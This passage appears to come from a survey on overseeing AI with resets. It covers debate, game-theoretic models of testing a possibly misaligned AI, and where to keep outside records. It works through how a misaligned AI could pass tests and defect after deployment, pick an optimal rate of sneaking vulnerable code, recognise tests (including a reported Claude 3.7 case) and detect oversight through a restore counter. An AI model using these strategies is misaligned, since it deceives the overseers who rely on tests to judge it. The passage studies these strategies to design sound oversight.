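But repeated questions can also hurt an honest debater. If it makes a careless mistake in 5% of its answers, ten answers have a 40% chance of including at least one mistake, which the opponent can show to the judge. The judge would need to see how often each answer occurred.

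Barnes and colleagues found the method promising in several practical examples, but people can't be copied or rewound. As one substitute, they proposed having a debater's partner leave the room and later answer from the earlier part of the debate, but they hadn't tested this. Guan and colleagues' rewinding method avoids the problem because it restores an actual AI system.

### Tests that an AI cannot remember

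An overseer can also use resets to keep an AI from knowing whether it is being tested. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies a company deciding whether to deploy an AI whose goals may differ from the company's. If the AI can recognise tests, it can behave well in all of them and then do what it wants after deployment, so the company learns nothing from them.

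Suppose instead that the company returns the AI to the same initial state before every test and makes the tests look exactly like real use. The AI can't tell tests from real use, so it has to behave well with the same probability γ in both. If the company deploys a misaligned AI, the AI gains R from a bad action and loses 1 from a good one. It gets 0 if the company doesn't deploy it.

If the company deploys only after N good actions in N tests, the misaligned AI's expected payoff is

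γ^N × (R(1 − γ) − γ).

The first factor is its chance of passing every test, and the second is what it can expect after deployment. The payoff is highest when

γ = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

For an AI with R = 9, this gives the following results:

| Tests | Probability of a good action each time | Chance of passing every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 10 | 82% | 13% |
| 100 | 89% | About 1 in 100,000 |

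More tests make the AI behave well more often, which Chen and colleagues call the disciplining effect. But it behaves well at most 90% of the time, because beyond that point it would prefer not to be deployed. Since it still takes some bad actions, a long series of tests will almost certainly catch it, which they call the screening effect. They prove that enough tests can make screening as accurate as the company likes.

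If the company can commit to its deployment rule in advance, screening still works when the AI gets partial clues about whether it is in a test. The company could also let the AI remember its tests and randomize how many there are, but this helps only if the company can commit to its rule.

The AI in this model makes a new random choice each time, so it can pass a test by luck. If it reused its random bits and got exactly the same input, it would act the same way after deployment as in the test, so one test would be enough.

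Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, give the example of a coding assistant that faces 1,000 tests and then writes 10,000 programs for real use. The company deploys it only if the tests find no deliberately vulnerable code. The value of the tests depends on what a misaligned assistant can do:

| Misaligned assistant | Chance of passing | Vulnerable programs if deployed |
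|---|---|---|
| Writes vulnerable code 1% of the time, whatever the situation | 0.004% | About 100 |
| Cannot recognise tests and chooses the best rate for itself | 37% | About 10 |
| Recognises every test | 100% | 10,000 |

The first row is their simple model. The second is calculated from the same numbers, assuming that the tests catch all vulnerable code and that the assistant tries to get as much of it as possible into real use. Its best strategy is to write vulnerable code 1 time in 1,001. This assistant passes the tests more than a third of the time, so passing doesn't show that it is aligned, but the need to pass keeps it from doing much more damage.

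The third case is the main weakness of this approach. Kovařík and colleagues report that models had already recognised some tests by 2025, and they expect this ability to improve. In one example, Claude 3.7 planned to give wrong answers, then reasoned that it was probably facing a test of its ethics and gave the correct ones. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) gives the similar example of Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests. Resetting the AI erases its memory of earlier tests, but the task itself may still reveal that it is a test. The theorems show what tests can achieve when the AI can't reliably recognise them, but they don't show that any existing test meets this condition.

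### Who should keep the outside record

Some protections against hostile resets would make this kind of oversight harder. If an agent can read a counter that survives restores, it can detect that a seller has rewound it. A misaligned agent could use the same counter to detect that its overseer is testing it.

The owner can avoid this conflict by keeping the record where the agent can't access it. For example, a bank can recognise a repeated payment without telling the agent that it has run before. The defence that Zheng and colleagues propose would also avoid the conflict for repeated payments, because the recorded response doesn't reveal the restore to the agent.
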